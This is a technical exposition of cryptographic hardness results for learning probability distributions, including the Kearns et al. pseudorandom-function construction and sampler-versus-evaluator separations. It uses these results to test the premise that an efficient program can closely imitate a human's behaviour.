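# Cryptographic hardness of learning distributions, and what it means for imitating a human

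## Stating the claim: what near-exact imitation by an efficient predictor means

Distribution learning belongs to computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples and how much computing that takes. A learner receives independent samples from an unknown probability distribution and outputs a close approximation to it. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) set up the subject in its present form. Statisticians already understood how the error shrinks as samples accumulate, but they knew little about how computing time grows with the complexity of the distribution. Some distributions are easy to sample from, yet no fast program can learn to imitate them if standard cryptography is secure.

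Several lines of work depend on imitating people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced program trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and a program that did so would be a very poor imitation. Their argument relies on the premise that such a program "will likely imitate humans well", and they describe the target of its training as indistinguishability from humans. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, consider imitating a single person, with a program that answers your emails as you would without the recipients noticing.

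The strong form of the premise is that a polynomial-time program, trained on a person's recorded behaviour, produces behaviour within a small error of that person's. "Polynomial-time", or "efficient", means that the running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input length and the inverse of the allowed error. A program that takes n³ steps on n bits takes eight times as long when the input length doubles, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long for each added bit and soon becomes impractical.

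Nobody can prove or refute the claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify which sources the learner must handle, what kind of program it must output, how to measure the error, or how much time and data it may use.

### Sources, outputs and resources

A guarantee for one known source is trivial, since a programmer could write that source's probabilities into the learner, which would then need no data. Theorists therefore fix a family of sources and require the learner to succeed on every member without being told which one it faces. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses the family of all distributions over n-bit strings that some program of at most s bits can sample within t steps. A distribution is efficiently samplable if some fast program, given random bits, produces samples from it. Placing a person in this family assumes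 that a program of that size and speed would behave as the person does, with the right probabilities. What a theorem about the family implies for one fixed person is a separate and difficult question.

The claim also needs a definition of a sample. The standard definition assumes independent draws, but a person supplies one long history in which each message depends on earlier ones.

Three kinds of output matter here. A sampler, which Kearns and colleagues called a generator, turns random bits into strings with the required distribution. An evaluator takes a string and returns its probability. A next-token predictor, also called an autoregressive model, takes the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a symbol such as a word fragment. Large language models are next-token predictors. An accurate next-token predictor is the most useful of the three, because its user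 can draw one token after another to get a sample, or multiply the probabilities along a finished text to evaluate it. With unlimited computing, a sampler can also serve as an evaluator. One can run it on every possible setting of its random bits and count how often the string comes up, as *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) explains. With 200 random bits that means 2²⁰⁰ runs, so the choice of output matters a great deal under a time limit.

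A family of sources is efficiently learnable if a single learner works for every source in the family, given any allowed error ε and failure probability δ. The learner takes m samples from the source, runs for T steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ outputs a program within ε of the source. The failure probability δ covers the chance of an unlucky batch of samples. Both m and T must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

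### Measuring how close two distributions are

The entropy of the true source P is the average of log₂(1/P(x)) over strings x drawn from P. It is the smallest average number of bits needed to encode the source's output. The cross-entropy of a model Q is the average of log₂(1/Q(x)), also over strings drawn from P. It is the average number of bits needed to encode the same output using the model's probabilities. Cross-entropy minus entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(P‖Q) and also called excess loss. It is the average number of extra bits needed when encoding with Q instead of P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

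Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether you see a text from the person or from the model. Even if you know both distributions, your best guess is right with probability one half plus half the distance. At a distance of 0.05, you would be right 52.5% of the time.

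If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model treats it as fair, the coin's entropy is 0.469 bits per toss and the model's cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the KL divergence is 0.531 bits. The total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of the total variation distance by half the KL divergence. This bound is tightest with KL in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the divergence here is 0.368 nats, and the bound on the total variation distance is 0.429, compared with the true value of 0.4.

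The inequality bounds total variation distance in terms of KL divergence, but not the reverse. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses and the model gives that outcome probability zero. The total variation distance can be as small as one in a million, while the KL divergence is infinite. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) states that no bound on KL in terms of total variation holds for all distributions. Goldberg and colleagues describe a partial fix. If the learned distribution has total variation error ε on n-bit strings, mixing it half and half with the uniform distribution limits the KL divergence to at most about εn bits, plus a constant.

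Text models are trained on next-token loss, which is the log of one over the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Summed over a text, these losses equal the log of one over the probability the model gave to the whole text. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over a whole text is likewise the sum, over positions, of the divergence in predicting the next token, averaged over beginnings of texts written by the true source. Over a thousand tosses of the biased coin, the fair-coin model's total loss is on average 531 bits higher than that of a model that knows the true bias.

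Because these losses add up, a small error per token can become a large one over a long text. A predictor that loses 0.01 bits per token more than the ideal loses 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, more over a thousand tokens. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1.86, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter for large divergences, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at about 1.6 nats, but here it is still 0.9995. The true distance may be much smaller than either bound, but a loss this large doesn't guarantee that. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 over a thousand tokens, the excess loss must stay below about seven millionths of a bit per token.

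A developer also cannot compute that excess from a training log, because the log records cross-entropy and the entropy of a human writer is unknown. For example, a model that treats a coin as fair has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per toss whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, so that number alone doesn't show whether the model is perfect.

Researchers who build imitations of actual people mostly use other tests, whose results can't be converted into either measure. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had 20 friends and colleagues each chat with both the system and the author for up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which was not significantly different from chance. This is weak evidence that the imitation is close, because even judges who were right 75% of the time in the long run would miss the usual threshold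 of significance in more than a third of such small experiments. A difference that people fail to notice can also still be large by other measures.

Work on "digital twins", language models set up to answer as one particular person, often divides a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a score of 1.0 means that the twin matches a participant's answers as well as the participant did when retaking the questions two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a score of about 88% for twins built from more than 500 answers per person. But Wellyanto and colleagues describe a set of 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes, in which twins built from the same kind of record had a correlation of only 0.20 with their own person's responses. Even a perfect score would not show that the twin's distribution is right. Suppose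 a person answers a question "yes" 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers match 58% of the time. A twin that always answers "yes" matches them 70% of the time, so it scores about 1.2 even though its total variation distance from the person is 0.3.

Some survey research does use total variation, but for groups rather than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a total variation distance of 0.0608 between simulated and real answers on opinion surveys. A simulation can match a population's distribution of answers and still mispredict every member's answers.

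*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator meant to make events unfold much as they would if the demonstrator, the person being imitated, had been acting all along. The imitator weighs many candidate models of the demonstrator and can hand a step back to the demonstrator when unsure. Under certain conditions, the paper uses the chain rule to bound the KL divergence over t steps by a constant times t^(2/3). After a million steps, the bound on the average divergence per step has fallen to a hundredth of the constant, but the bound on the total has grown to ten thousand times the constant, which is too large to show that the whole history resembles the demonstrator's. The paper also takes KL in the opposite direction, from imitator to demonstrator, which heavily penalizes the imitator for doing things the demonstrator almost never would, but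 only lightly for leaving out things the demonstrator does. Finally, the result doesn't limit the imitator's running time, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this imitator as intractable, so the result cannot support a claim about a polynomial-time program.

### Closeness to a fast observer

Total variation distance measures how well an observer with unlimited computing power can tell two distributions apart. Cryptographers use a weaker standard, under which two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from each with probabilities that differ by less than one over any polynomial.

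The gap between the two standards can be very large. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random. Stream ciphers encrypt messages by combining them with such a string. Suppose a generator stretches 128 bits to 256. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a truly random string is one of its possible outputs with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The total variation distance between the generator's output and true randomness is therefore almost 1, even though no efficient test can tell them apart. An imitation of a person could likewise pass every efficient test while being almost as far from the person as two distributions can be.

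A pseudorandom function does the same for a whole table of answers. It has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a truly random function, even if the algorithm can choose the inputs and see the outputs. A bank card that answers each challenge number with a code computed from a hidden key works this way.

Both objects rest on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, where inverting means finding any input that gives the observed output. The textbook candidate is multiplication of two large random primes. A computer does this in an instant, but no published method factors the product in reasonable time on an ordinary machine. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If one does, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from it, and a pseudorandom function from the generator. Goldberg and colleagues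 note that the existence of any one of the three implies the other two. The pseudorandom function feeds its key to a generator that doubles the length of its input. If the first bit of the function's input is 0, it keeps the left half of the result; otherwise it keeps the right half. It then feeds that half back into the generator and repeats the process for the next bit, until it has used every bit.

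### Too little data, too little time, and two kinds of hardness

A learner can fail because the samples do not contain the answer, or because finding the answer in them takes too long. A random table is an example of the first case, and a pseudorandom function is an example of the second.

Consider a family of 2¹²⁸ functions, each mapping 128-bit inputs to single bits and specified by a 128-bit key. By a classical bound that Goldberg and colleagues reproduce, if a learner has m ≥ (ln 2¹²⁸ + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled examples and finds any member consistent with them, then with confidence 1 − δ that member will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs. For 1% error and 99% confidence, m is about 9,300, a modest data set. But finding a consistent key by brute force is infeasible, since a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them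 all. If the function is pseudorandom, there is no efficient shortcut.

If the function is replaced with a table of 2¹²⁸ independent random bits, the same 9,300 examples reveal 9,300 entries and nothing about the rest, however much computing power the learner has. A fast learner cannot tell the two cases apart. More computing power would help it predict the function but not the table, which would require more data. Cryptographic hardness results concern the function, so pointing out that the learner will have plenty of recordings of the person does not answer them.

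"Hard" also has two meanings. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some input, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a good share of the inputs that some fast procedure generates. Worst-case hardness may not matter in practice, since a route planner that fails on a few contrived maps is still useful. Cryptography needs hardness on average, because a cipher that is weak for one key in ten is not secure. Worst-case hardness may exist without average-case hardness. Goldberg and colleagues recall two possible worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described. In "Heuristica", some problems are hard in the worst case, but every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, is easy on typical inputs. In "Pessiland", some NP problems are hard on typical inputs too, but one-way functions still do not exist.

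An efficient learner must succeed on every source in its family, so a single source on which it fails refutes a claim of learnability. The learner might still succeed on most sources, perhaps including the person in question. Pseudorandom functions give a stronger result, because the learner fails on a source whose key is picked at random.

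## How a pseudorandom function makes a distribution unlearnable

In 1994 Kearns and colleagues used pseudorandom functions to build a family of distributions. With it they proved that if a one-way function exists, no efficient algorithm can learn every distribution that a polynomial-size circuit can sample from (Theorem 17). A circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it models a fast program for inputs of one length. The theorem covers both learners that output a sampler and learners that output an evaluator.

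### The hard family

A pseudorandom function f_k that maps n bits to n bits using a secret key k defines a distribution D_k. Each sample from D_k is n random bits x followed by f_k(x), 2n bits in total. For example, a log of random challenge numbers and the codes a bank card returned for them is a set of samples from such a distribution.

Anyone with the key can sample from D_k quickly by picking a random x and outputting (x, f_k(x)). They can also easily compute the probability of any string (x, y), which is 2⁻ⁿ if y = f_k(x) and zero otherwise. So every distribution in the family has a small sampler and a small evaluator, and the only difficulty is finding either one from samples.

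The first half of each sample is random, and any program can imitate it. The second half looks just as random to every efficient program that lacks the key, although the first half determines it completely. To imitate D_k, a program has to produce the right second half for values of x that never appeared among its samples.

### Why no efficient learner can output a good sampler

The proof shows that a good learner would break the pseudorandom function. It uses an exam that the cryptographers Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali devised. A program queries f_k on as many inputs as it has time for, then names an input x that it has not queried. It receives f_k(x) and a random n-bit string, in random order, and passes if it picks out f_k(x). A family of functions is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient program passes noticeably more than half the time, where "noticeably" means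 by at least one over some polynomial in n.

Suppose an efficient learner could reliably output a sampler whose KL divergence from D_k is at most b bits. A program could then take the exam as follows.

1. The program draws random inputs, queries f_k on each one and gives the pairs to the learner. These pairs are true samples from D_k, so the learner returns a sampler within b bits of D_k.

2. This sampler must produce correct pairs fairly often. Encoding a pair takes n bits with the true probabilities, and at most n + b bits on average with the sampler's. It follows that for at least one in n of the possible values of x, the sampler gives the correct pair a probability of at least 2^(−n−b−2). Otherwise more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of the pairs would each cost over n + b + 2 bits, and the average would exceed n + b. Adding up these 2ⁿ/n pairs, the sampler produces a correct pair with probability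 at least 1/(4n·2^b).

3. Almost all of those pairs are new. The learner saw only polynomially many of the 2ⁿ correct pairs, so the sampler produces a correct pair that the learner never saw with probability at least 1/(5n·2^b).

4. The program runs the sampler once and gets a pair (x, y). If x is new, the program names it as the exam input. If one of the two strings it then receives equals y, it picks that string, and otherwise it tosses a coin. It passes with probability one half plus about half the chance of a new correct pair.

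If b is ten times log₂ n, then 2^b is n¹⁰, and the program beats a coin toss by about 1/(10n¹¹). This is one over a polynomial in n, and by the definition of a pseudorandom function, no efficient program can have an advantage that large. The same argument works for any fixed multiple of log n, so no efficient learner can guarantee a sampler within that many bits of D_k, let alone within the small fraction of a bit that near-exact imitation requires.

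Step 2 can also be made tighter. D_k puts all its probability on correct pairs, so a model that gives those pairs a total probability of q needs at least log₂(1/q) extra bits per sample. A sampler within 10 bits of D_k therefore produces a correct pair with probability at least 1/1,024, whatever n is.

The argument works only for b up to a constant multiple of log n. If b grows any faster, 2^b outgrows every polynomial and correct pairs become too rare for the exam to detect. For some families, a sampler can in fact beat a larger lower bound. Suppose the keys have only √n bits, which still allows a secure function because √n grows polynomially. A sampler that draws a new random key for every sample picks the true key with probability 2^(−√n), so it gives each correct pair at least 2^(−√n) times its true probability. Its KL divergence from D_k is therefore at most √n bits, although it has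 learned nothing from the data.

Kearns and colleagues published only a sketch of this proof. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) gives the full proof and extends it to total variation distance. The extension is a stronger result because, by Pinsker's inequality, any family that is efficiently learnable in KL divergence is also efficiently learnable in total variation distance. The proof allows the learner to fail half the time and requires it to come within a distance of 1/n when it succeeds. The resulting program would then pass the exam with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(7n).

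The same reasoning rules out learning even a much worse imitation. Correct pairs have probability 1 under D_k, so a sampler at total variation distance d from D_k produces a correct pair with probability at least 1 − d. At a distance of 0.99, it would still be right in at least one run in a hundred on average, which is enough to pass the exam noticeably more than half the time. So no efficient learner can guarantee a distance of even 0.99.

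The argument also covers learners that work for only some keys. On keys where the learner fails, the program almost always ends up tossing a coin, so those keys don't offset the gain from keys where it succeeds. Success on even one key in a thousand would raise the average pass rate noticeably, so an efficient learner must fail on all but a negligible share of keys. Letting the learner choose the values of x on which it sees f_k wouldn't help, since the program can query those values too.

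Goldberg and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof for functions that output a single bit. After training, the tester draws one pair from the learned sampler and accepts if x is new and the bit is right. If the samples come from a pseudorandom function, an accurate sampler passes almost every time, but if they come from a truly random function, no sampler passes more than about half the time. One output bit is enough to rule out accurate learning but not to produce a large gap, because a sampler that guesses the bit at random is only 1 bit from the true distribution in KL divergence and 0.5 in total variation distance. The failure is much more severe for the 1994 family because its functions output n bits.

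### The larger gap for evaluators

An evaluator must assign probabilities that sum to 1 over all 2²ⁿ strings of length 2n. The simplest evaluator gives every string the same probability, 2⁻²ⁿ. It uses 2n bits to encode each pair when n would be enough, so its KL divergence from D_k is exactly n. No efficient learner can do much better than this.

Suppose an efficient learner could output an evaluator E with a divergence of at most (1 − c)n bits, for some constant c > 0. A tester has access to a function that is either f_k or truly random. It draws random inputs, looks up the function's values, and runs the learner on the pairs to get E. Then it draws one more random x, looks up the value y, and accepts if E gives (x, y) a probability of at least 2^(−2n+cn/2), which is far above the 2⁻²ⁿ that the uniform distribution gives each pair.

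The analysis uses Markov's inequality twice. By this inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds *a* times its average with probability at most 1/*a*.

If the function is truly random, y is a random string independent of E, unless x repeats a training input, which happens with negligible probability. So (x, y) is a uniformly random string of 2n bits. The average of E over all such strings is 2⁻²ⁿ, because its values add up to 1. By Markov's inequality, the tester accepts with probability at most 2^(−cn/2).

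If the function is f_k, the code length of a pair under E, log₂(1/E(x, y)), averages at most n + (1 − c)n = (2 − c)n bits. The tester rejects only when the code length exceeds (2 − c/2)n bits. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most (2 − c)/(2 − c/2), so the tester accepts with probability at least c/(4 − c). When c is 0.1, this lower bound is 2.6% for every n, while the acceptance rate for a random function falls to about one in 10¹⁵ at n = 1,000. The tester would therefore distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, which contradicts pseudorandomness, so no such learner exists.

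The bound gets sharper if c shrinks as n grows. Suppose the learner's evaluator saves 3 log₂ n bits per pair compared with the uniform guess. The tester then accepts f_k with probability at least 0.75 log₂ n / n and a random function with probability at most 1/n^1.5. The gap between these probabilities is still noticeable, so for large n every efficiently learned evaluator has a divergence of at least n − 3 log₂ n bits on most keys.

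The proof requires E's probabilities to add up to at most 1. Otherwise, a program that returned 1 for every string would always pass. A next-token predictor meets this condition automatically. Its next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every step, so the products of those probabilities along whole strings also add up to 1.

Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues proved a version for total variation distance in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (2022). For any fixed distance below 1/9, no efficient learner can output an evaluator within that distance while keeping its failure probability noticeably below 1/5. Their tester takes two pairs with the same random x, one with the correct second half and one with a wrong second half, and picks the pair to which the evaluator assigns a suitably high probability. With a good evaluator, the tester picks the correct pair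 with probability at least 5/8.

Their proof also needs only a weak pseudorandom function, whose values must look random to observers who see them on random inputs, but not necessarily to observers who choose the inputs. The threshold test above doesn't choose inputs either, so it also works with a weak pseudorandom function. The proof for samplers doesn't carry over, because the sampler produces the new x and the program must be able to name that x in the exam. Pirnay and colleagues list as an open question whether weak pseudorandom functions also make samplers hard to learn.

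### An example with 128 bits

Suppose that the key, x and f_k(x) each have 128 bits, as in the cipher AES-128. Given the key, each pair has 128 bits of entropy, because x is random and the key and x determine f_k(x). If the function is secure, an efficient evaluator without the key needs about 256 bits per pair, as if both halves were random. A file of a million pairs takes 32 megabytes. Someone with the key can compress it to 16 megabytes plus the 16 bytes of the key, but no one else can feasibly compress it.

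The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but at a fixed size the same test turns any sizeable reduction in bits into an attack on the cipher. Suppose a trained model averages 236 bits per fresh pair instead of 256, and the test's threshold is 246 bits. For f_k, Markov's inequality implies that at most 236/246 of the pairs need more than 246 bits, so at least 4% need 246 or fewer. For a random function, at most 0.1% do. In a thousand fresh pairs, that is an average of at least 40 for f_k and at most one for a random function, so counting these pairs distinguishes the cipher from a random function.

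Two pairs are enough in principle to determine the key, and with it the whole distribution. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, and each wrong key fits a given pair with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so about one wrong key is expected to fit the first pair by accident. The expected number that fit both pairs is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The general bound in the previous section required about 9,300 examples because each example there revealed one bit, whereas each pair here reveals 128. Although two pairs are enough data, finding the key by search takes up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, trials.

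More pairs don't shorten that search. Memorizing them doesn't help either, because a model that stored a billion pairs would find one of its stored values of x in only about one of every 3 × 10²⁹ fresh samples. The training loss wouldn't show that the model had missed anything, since it would settle at 1 bit for each bit of the second half, just as it would for real noise.

### Why the form of the output makes no difference

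The proofs use the learner's output only by running it. The program in the sampler proof draws one sample from it, and the tester in the evaluator proof uses it to compute one probability. Neither depends on how the output works internally, so the result holds whether the output is a neural network, a table of stored examples, or any other program.

The sampler that the learner outputs must run in polynomial time. Without that limit, a learner could return two pairs and a program that searches all the keys each time someone asks for a sample. The learner would finish at once and its sampler would be essentially exact, but each sample would take longer than a human lifetime to produce. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) makes the same restriction for functions, counting a learner as efficient only if its hypotheses are also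 fast to evaluate.

Earlier hardness results for distributions depended on the form of the learner's answer, and theorists call such results representation-dependent. In 1992 Naoki Abe and Manfred Warmuth showed that probabilistic automata over a large alphabet are hard to learn if the learner must answer in a prescribed form. A probabilistic automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them at random and emits a symbol at each move.

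The form in which a learner must give its answer can determine whether learning is hard, as in a standard example from function learning that Servedio works through. The unknown rule is an OR of three terms, each an AND of some variables or their negations. A learner that must answer with a rule of the same form could be used to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour, which is a famously hard problem. Given a graph with n points, make an example for each point with a single 0, at that point's position, and label it "yes". Then make an example for each line with 0s at its two endpoints, and label it "no". A three-term rule fits all the examples exactly when three colours are enough. But learning becomes easy if the learner may instead answer with an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or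 negations.

A hardness result of this kind can't refute a claim about imitation, because whoever makes the claim can switch to a different kind of model. Kearns and colleagues looked for results that hold whatever form the model takes. For automata, they found such a result only for evaluators, and it assumes that noisy parity is hard to learn. For samplers, they had to use pseudorandom functions.

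*Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when learning distributions is hard on average over an efficiently generated choice of source. Without one-way functions, learning would therefore be possible on typical sources. The equivalence holds whether the learner must output a member of the family or may output any efficient sampler.

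The practical success of language models doesn't contradict the theorem because, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, the theorem concerns guarantees over unrestricted circuits. Nobody knows of such a guarantee for the learning algorithms that companies deploy, or of a way to use those algorithms to break standard cryptography.

### Learning a function versus learning its distribution

Hardness results for learning functions came before those for learning distributions. Leslie Valiant observed in his 1984 paper on learnability that no efficient program can learn a pseudorandom function, even if it can choose its examples. In Servedio's version of the argument, a successful learner would output an accurate rule when trained on a pseudorandom function but could not do so when trained on a random one, so testing the rule on a few fresh examples would tell the two apart.

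Michael Kearns and Valiant later based the hardness of learning on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt messages herself to produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. If decryption were learnable from such pairs, she could read other people's messages. In one of the systems Kearns and Valiant used, encryption cubes the message and keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, while decryption raises the result to a secret power. They also added the successive squares of the ciphertext to the input. An eavesdropper can compute these squares herself, so decryption stays hard to learn, but with the squares given, a logical formula of polynomial size can decrypt. Even formulas of this size are therefore hard to learn if the encryption is secure.

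These results concern learning a function, which is a different task from imitation. A function learner must correctly label any x it is given, while a sampler produces its own x and needs only a label that fits it. An evaluator is closer to a function learner. If the labels have at most about log n bits, a program can try every possible label for a given x and pick the one the evaluator gives the highest probability. Pirnay and colleagues show that this rule is wrong on a fraction of inputs that is at most twice the total variation distance between the evaluator's distribution and the true one. So if such a function is hard to learn, an evaluator for its input-label pairs is also hard to learn.

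If one-way permutations exist, some functions f are hard to learn even though an efficient learner can reproduce the distribution of pairs (x, f(x)) exactly. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) constructs such functions. A one-way permutation g is a one-way function that shuffles the strings of a given length, so each output comes from exactly one input.

This is possible with such a g and a secret string r of the same length. Each input consists of a selector bit and a string z. If the selector is 0, the label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of 1s that z has in the positions where r has a 1. If the selector is 1, the label is the same parity computed for the string that g maps to z. The examples with selector 0 give linear equations in the bits of r, which a learner can solve to find r. It can then draw a random string w, compute the label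 from w and r, and output that label with either w and selector 0 or g(w) and selector 1. These examples have exactly the right distribution. But predicting the label of a given z with selector 1 requires learning something about the string that g maps to z, and the one-wayness of g rules that out.

A proof that someone's answers are hard to predict doesn't by itself show that they are hard to imitate. The family D_k is also hard for samplers, because a sampler can't make the task easier by choosing x before y or y before x.

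Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, found that learning to label strings can be hard when learning to generate them is easy, and vice versa. In their setting, the learner sees random strings that satisfy an unknown rule and must learn to produce more of them. If one-way functions exist, this is easy for some class of rules even though no efficient program can predict labels one at a time with few mistakes when an adversary chooses the strings. For another class, it is easy to find a rule that fits any set of labelled examples and to sample strings that satisfy a given rule, yet no efficient learner can produce new strings from the positive examples alone. This second result assumes a particular kind of secure digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can make a new one.

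## Checking the promised output: learning to sample versus learning to compute probabilities

No efficient learner can produce either a sampler or an evaluator (a program that computes probabilities) for sources built from pseudorandom functions. For some other sources, an efficient learner can produce one but not the other. A guarantee that a learner can sample from a source therefore doesn't imply that it can compute the source's probabilities, or vice versa.

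### Easy to sample, hard to evaluate

One family that Kearns and colleagues studied uses only OR gates. The source tosses hidden fair coins, each landing 0 or 1, and outputs n bits. Each output bit is the OR of at most k of the coins, so it is 0 only if all of those coins land 0. Output bits can share coins, so they can depend on one another in complicated ways.

When k is a small constant, a learner can work out the wiring from samples. A bit that depends on three coins is 0 one time in eight, so how often a bit is 0 shows how many coins it depends on. Two such three-coin bits are both 0 one time in 64 if they share no coins, one time in 32 if they share one, and one time in 16 if they share two. The learner adds the output bits one by one and uses these overlaps to decide which coins feed each new bit. It needs to examine only about 2 log₂ k + 2 bits at a time, because the overlaps among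 small groups of bits determine those among larger groups. With high probability, it recovers a circuit that generates exactly the source's distribution.

Even when the exact circuit is known, computing the probability of an output can be very hard. Suppose a host has n possible guests, and some pairs of them are feuding. The source tosses one coin per guest, where 1 means the guest stays away, and one coin per pair of guests. For each pair, it outputs the pair's coin and the OR of that coin with the two guests' coins. Consider the output in which the pair coin is 0 for every feuding pair and 1 for every other pair, and all the OR bits are 1. For a feuding pair, the OR bit is 1 only if at least one of the two stays away. The probability of this output is therefore 2^(−n(n−1)/2), the chance of those pair coins, times the share of possible guest lists that keep every feuding pair apart, so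 computing it amounts to counting those lists. With three guests, one of whom is feuding with the other two, five of the eight lists qualify, and the probability is 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64.

An exact evaluator would therefore let the host count the acceptable guest lists for any set of feuds. This counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions of every problem in NP. Theorists think such a method is very unlikely to exist.

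The result doesn't rule out an evaluator that is accurate on average, because such an evaluator may be wrong on rare outputs. In the guest-list circuit, typical outputs are easy to evaluate. If a pair's coin and its OR bit are both 0, both guests' coins must be 0. Once a guest's coin is known to be 0, the OR bits of that guest's other pairs reveal more coins. With 50 guests, this reasoning recovers all 1,275 coins for all but about one output in 26,000, and each output it recovers has probability 2^(−1,275). The OR-gate family therefore separates samplers from exact evaluators only in the worst case. A second family from the same paper separates them on average, under a cryptographic assumption.

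### A coin hidden in a number

Each source in this family publishes a number N, the product of two large secret primes. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some x² is divided by N. A quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, identifies about half of all numbers as non-squares. Of the numbers that pass this check, half are squares and half are not. Someone who knows the two primes can easily tell which are squares. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm without the primes does noticeably better than chance.

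The source also has a secret bias r and a fixed non-square z that passes the quick check. For each sample it picks a random x and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability r. It outputs N along with x² modulo N for heads or z·x² modulo N for tails. Kearns and colleagues called the family "Hidden Coin".

For example, if N is 21 and z is 20, heads gives 1, 4 or 16, and tails gives 5, 17 or 20. Anyone who knows that 3 divides 21 can tell how the coin landed, because the heads numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and the tails numbers leave remainder 2. When the primes have hundreds of digits, there is no known practical way to tell without knowing them.

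A learner can still copy the coin. It stores a large sample, and to produce a new output, it picks a stored number at random and multiplies it by the square of a fresh random number, modulo N. The result is always the same type, heads or tails, as the stored number. For example, 17 is tails, and multiplying it by 2² gives 68, which leaves remainder 5, also tails. The result is equally likely to be any number of its type, so the sampler produces heads with probability equal to the share of heads in the stored sample. With 10,000 stored numbers, that share is within 0.01 of r at least about 95% of the time, and the total variation distance is then also at most 0.01.

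The learner never determines r. It cannot tell samples from a coin that always lands heads apart from samples from a coin that always lands tails, although the two sources have no output in common.

An accurate evaluator, by contrast, would break the assumption. Suppose you want to know whether a number y is a square modulo N. You can make as many samples as you like from the source with r = 1 by squaring random numbers, and give them to the learner. The evaluator it returns must assign much higher probabilities to squares than to non-squares. You can then multiply y by a random square, which turns it into a typical number of its type, and use the evaluator to compute the product's probability. A high value means that y is a square.

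The sampler keeps its whole training sample because it cannot count the heads in it. If it could, it would need to store only N, z and one fraction. Instead, halving the error requires storing about four times as many numbers. Kearns and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that any efficient learner here must output a sampler whose size grows at least as fast as some power of 1/ε. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, later showed for other distributions that the learned program must have a size proportional to 1/ε, whether it is a sampler or an evaluator. By contrast, any efficiently learnable class of functions has an efficient learner whose output grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles that logarithm but multiplies 1/ε by 100. Naor's proof uses pseudorandom generators, and Tewari notes that natural families may still have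 compact samplers.

A program that did nothing with its 10,000 stored numbers except repeat them would be at a distance of almost 1 from the source, because those numbers are a negligible share of the possible outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues hold the training data fixed when they measure the distance, so that a learner cannot succeed by copying.

The need to store so much also depends on using total variation distance, a strict measure of closeness. A sampler that outputs random numbers passing the quick check only needs to store N. Its total variation distance from the source can be as large as 0.5, but no efficient test can tell the two apart.

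### Easy to evaluate, hard to sample

With enough time, anyone can turn an evaluator into a sampler by drawing random strings and keeping each one with a chance proportional to its probability. This takes far too long when only a tiny fraction of strings are likely. A random string of a thousand characters, for instance, is practically never a working computer program. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a learned rule for recognising valid strings can be almost perfect on random strings and still be useless for producing valid ones. If almost all random strings are invalid, a rule that rejects everything is right nearly every time.

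Naor built a family of distributions that an efficient learner can evaluate but cannot sample from, even approximately. According to Tewari, public information is enough to compute the probability of any outcome, but producing a new valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function without its secret key.

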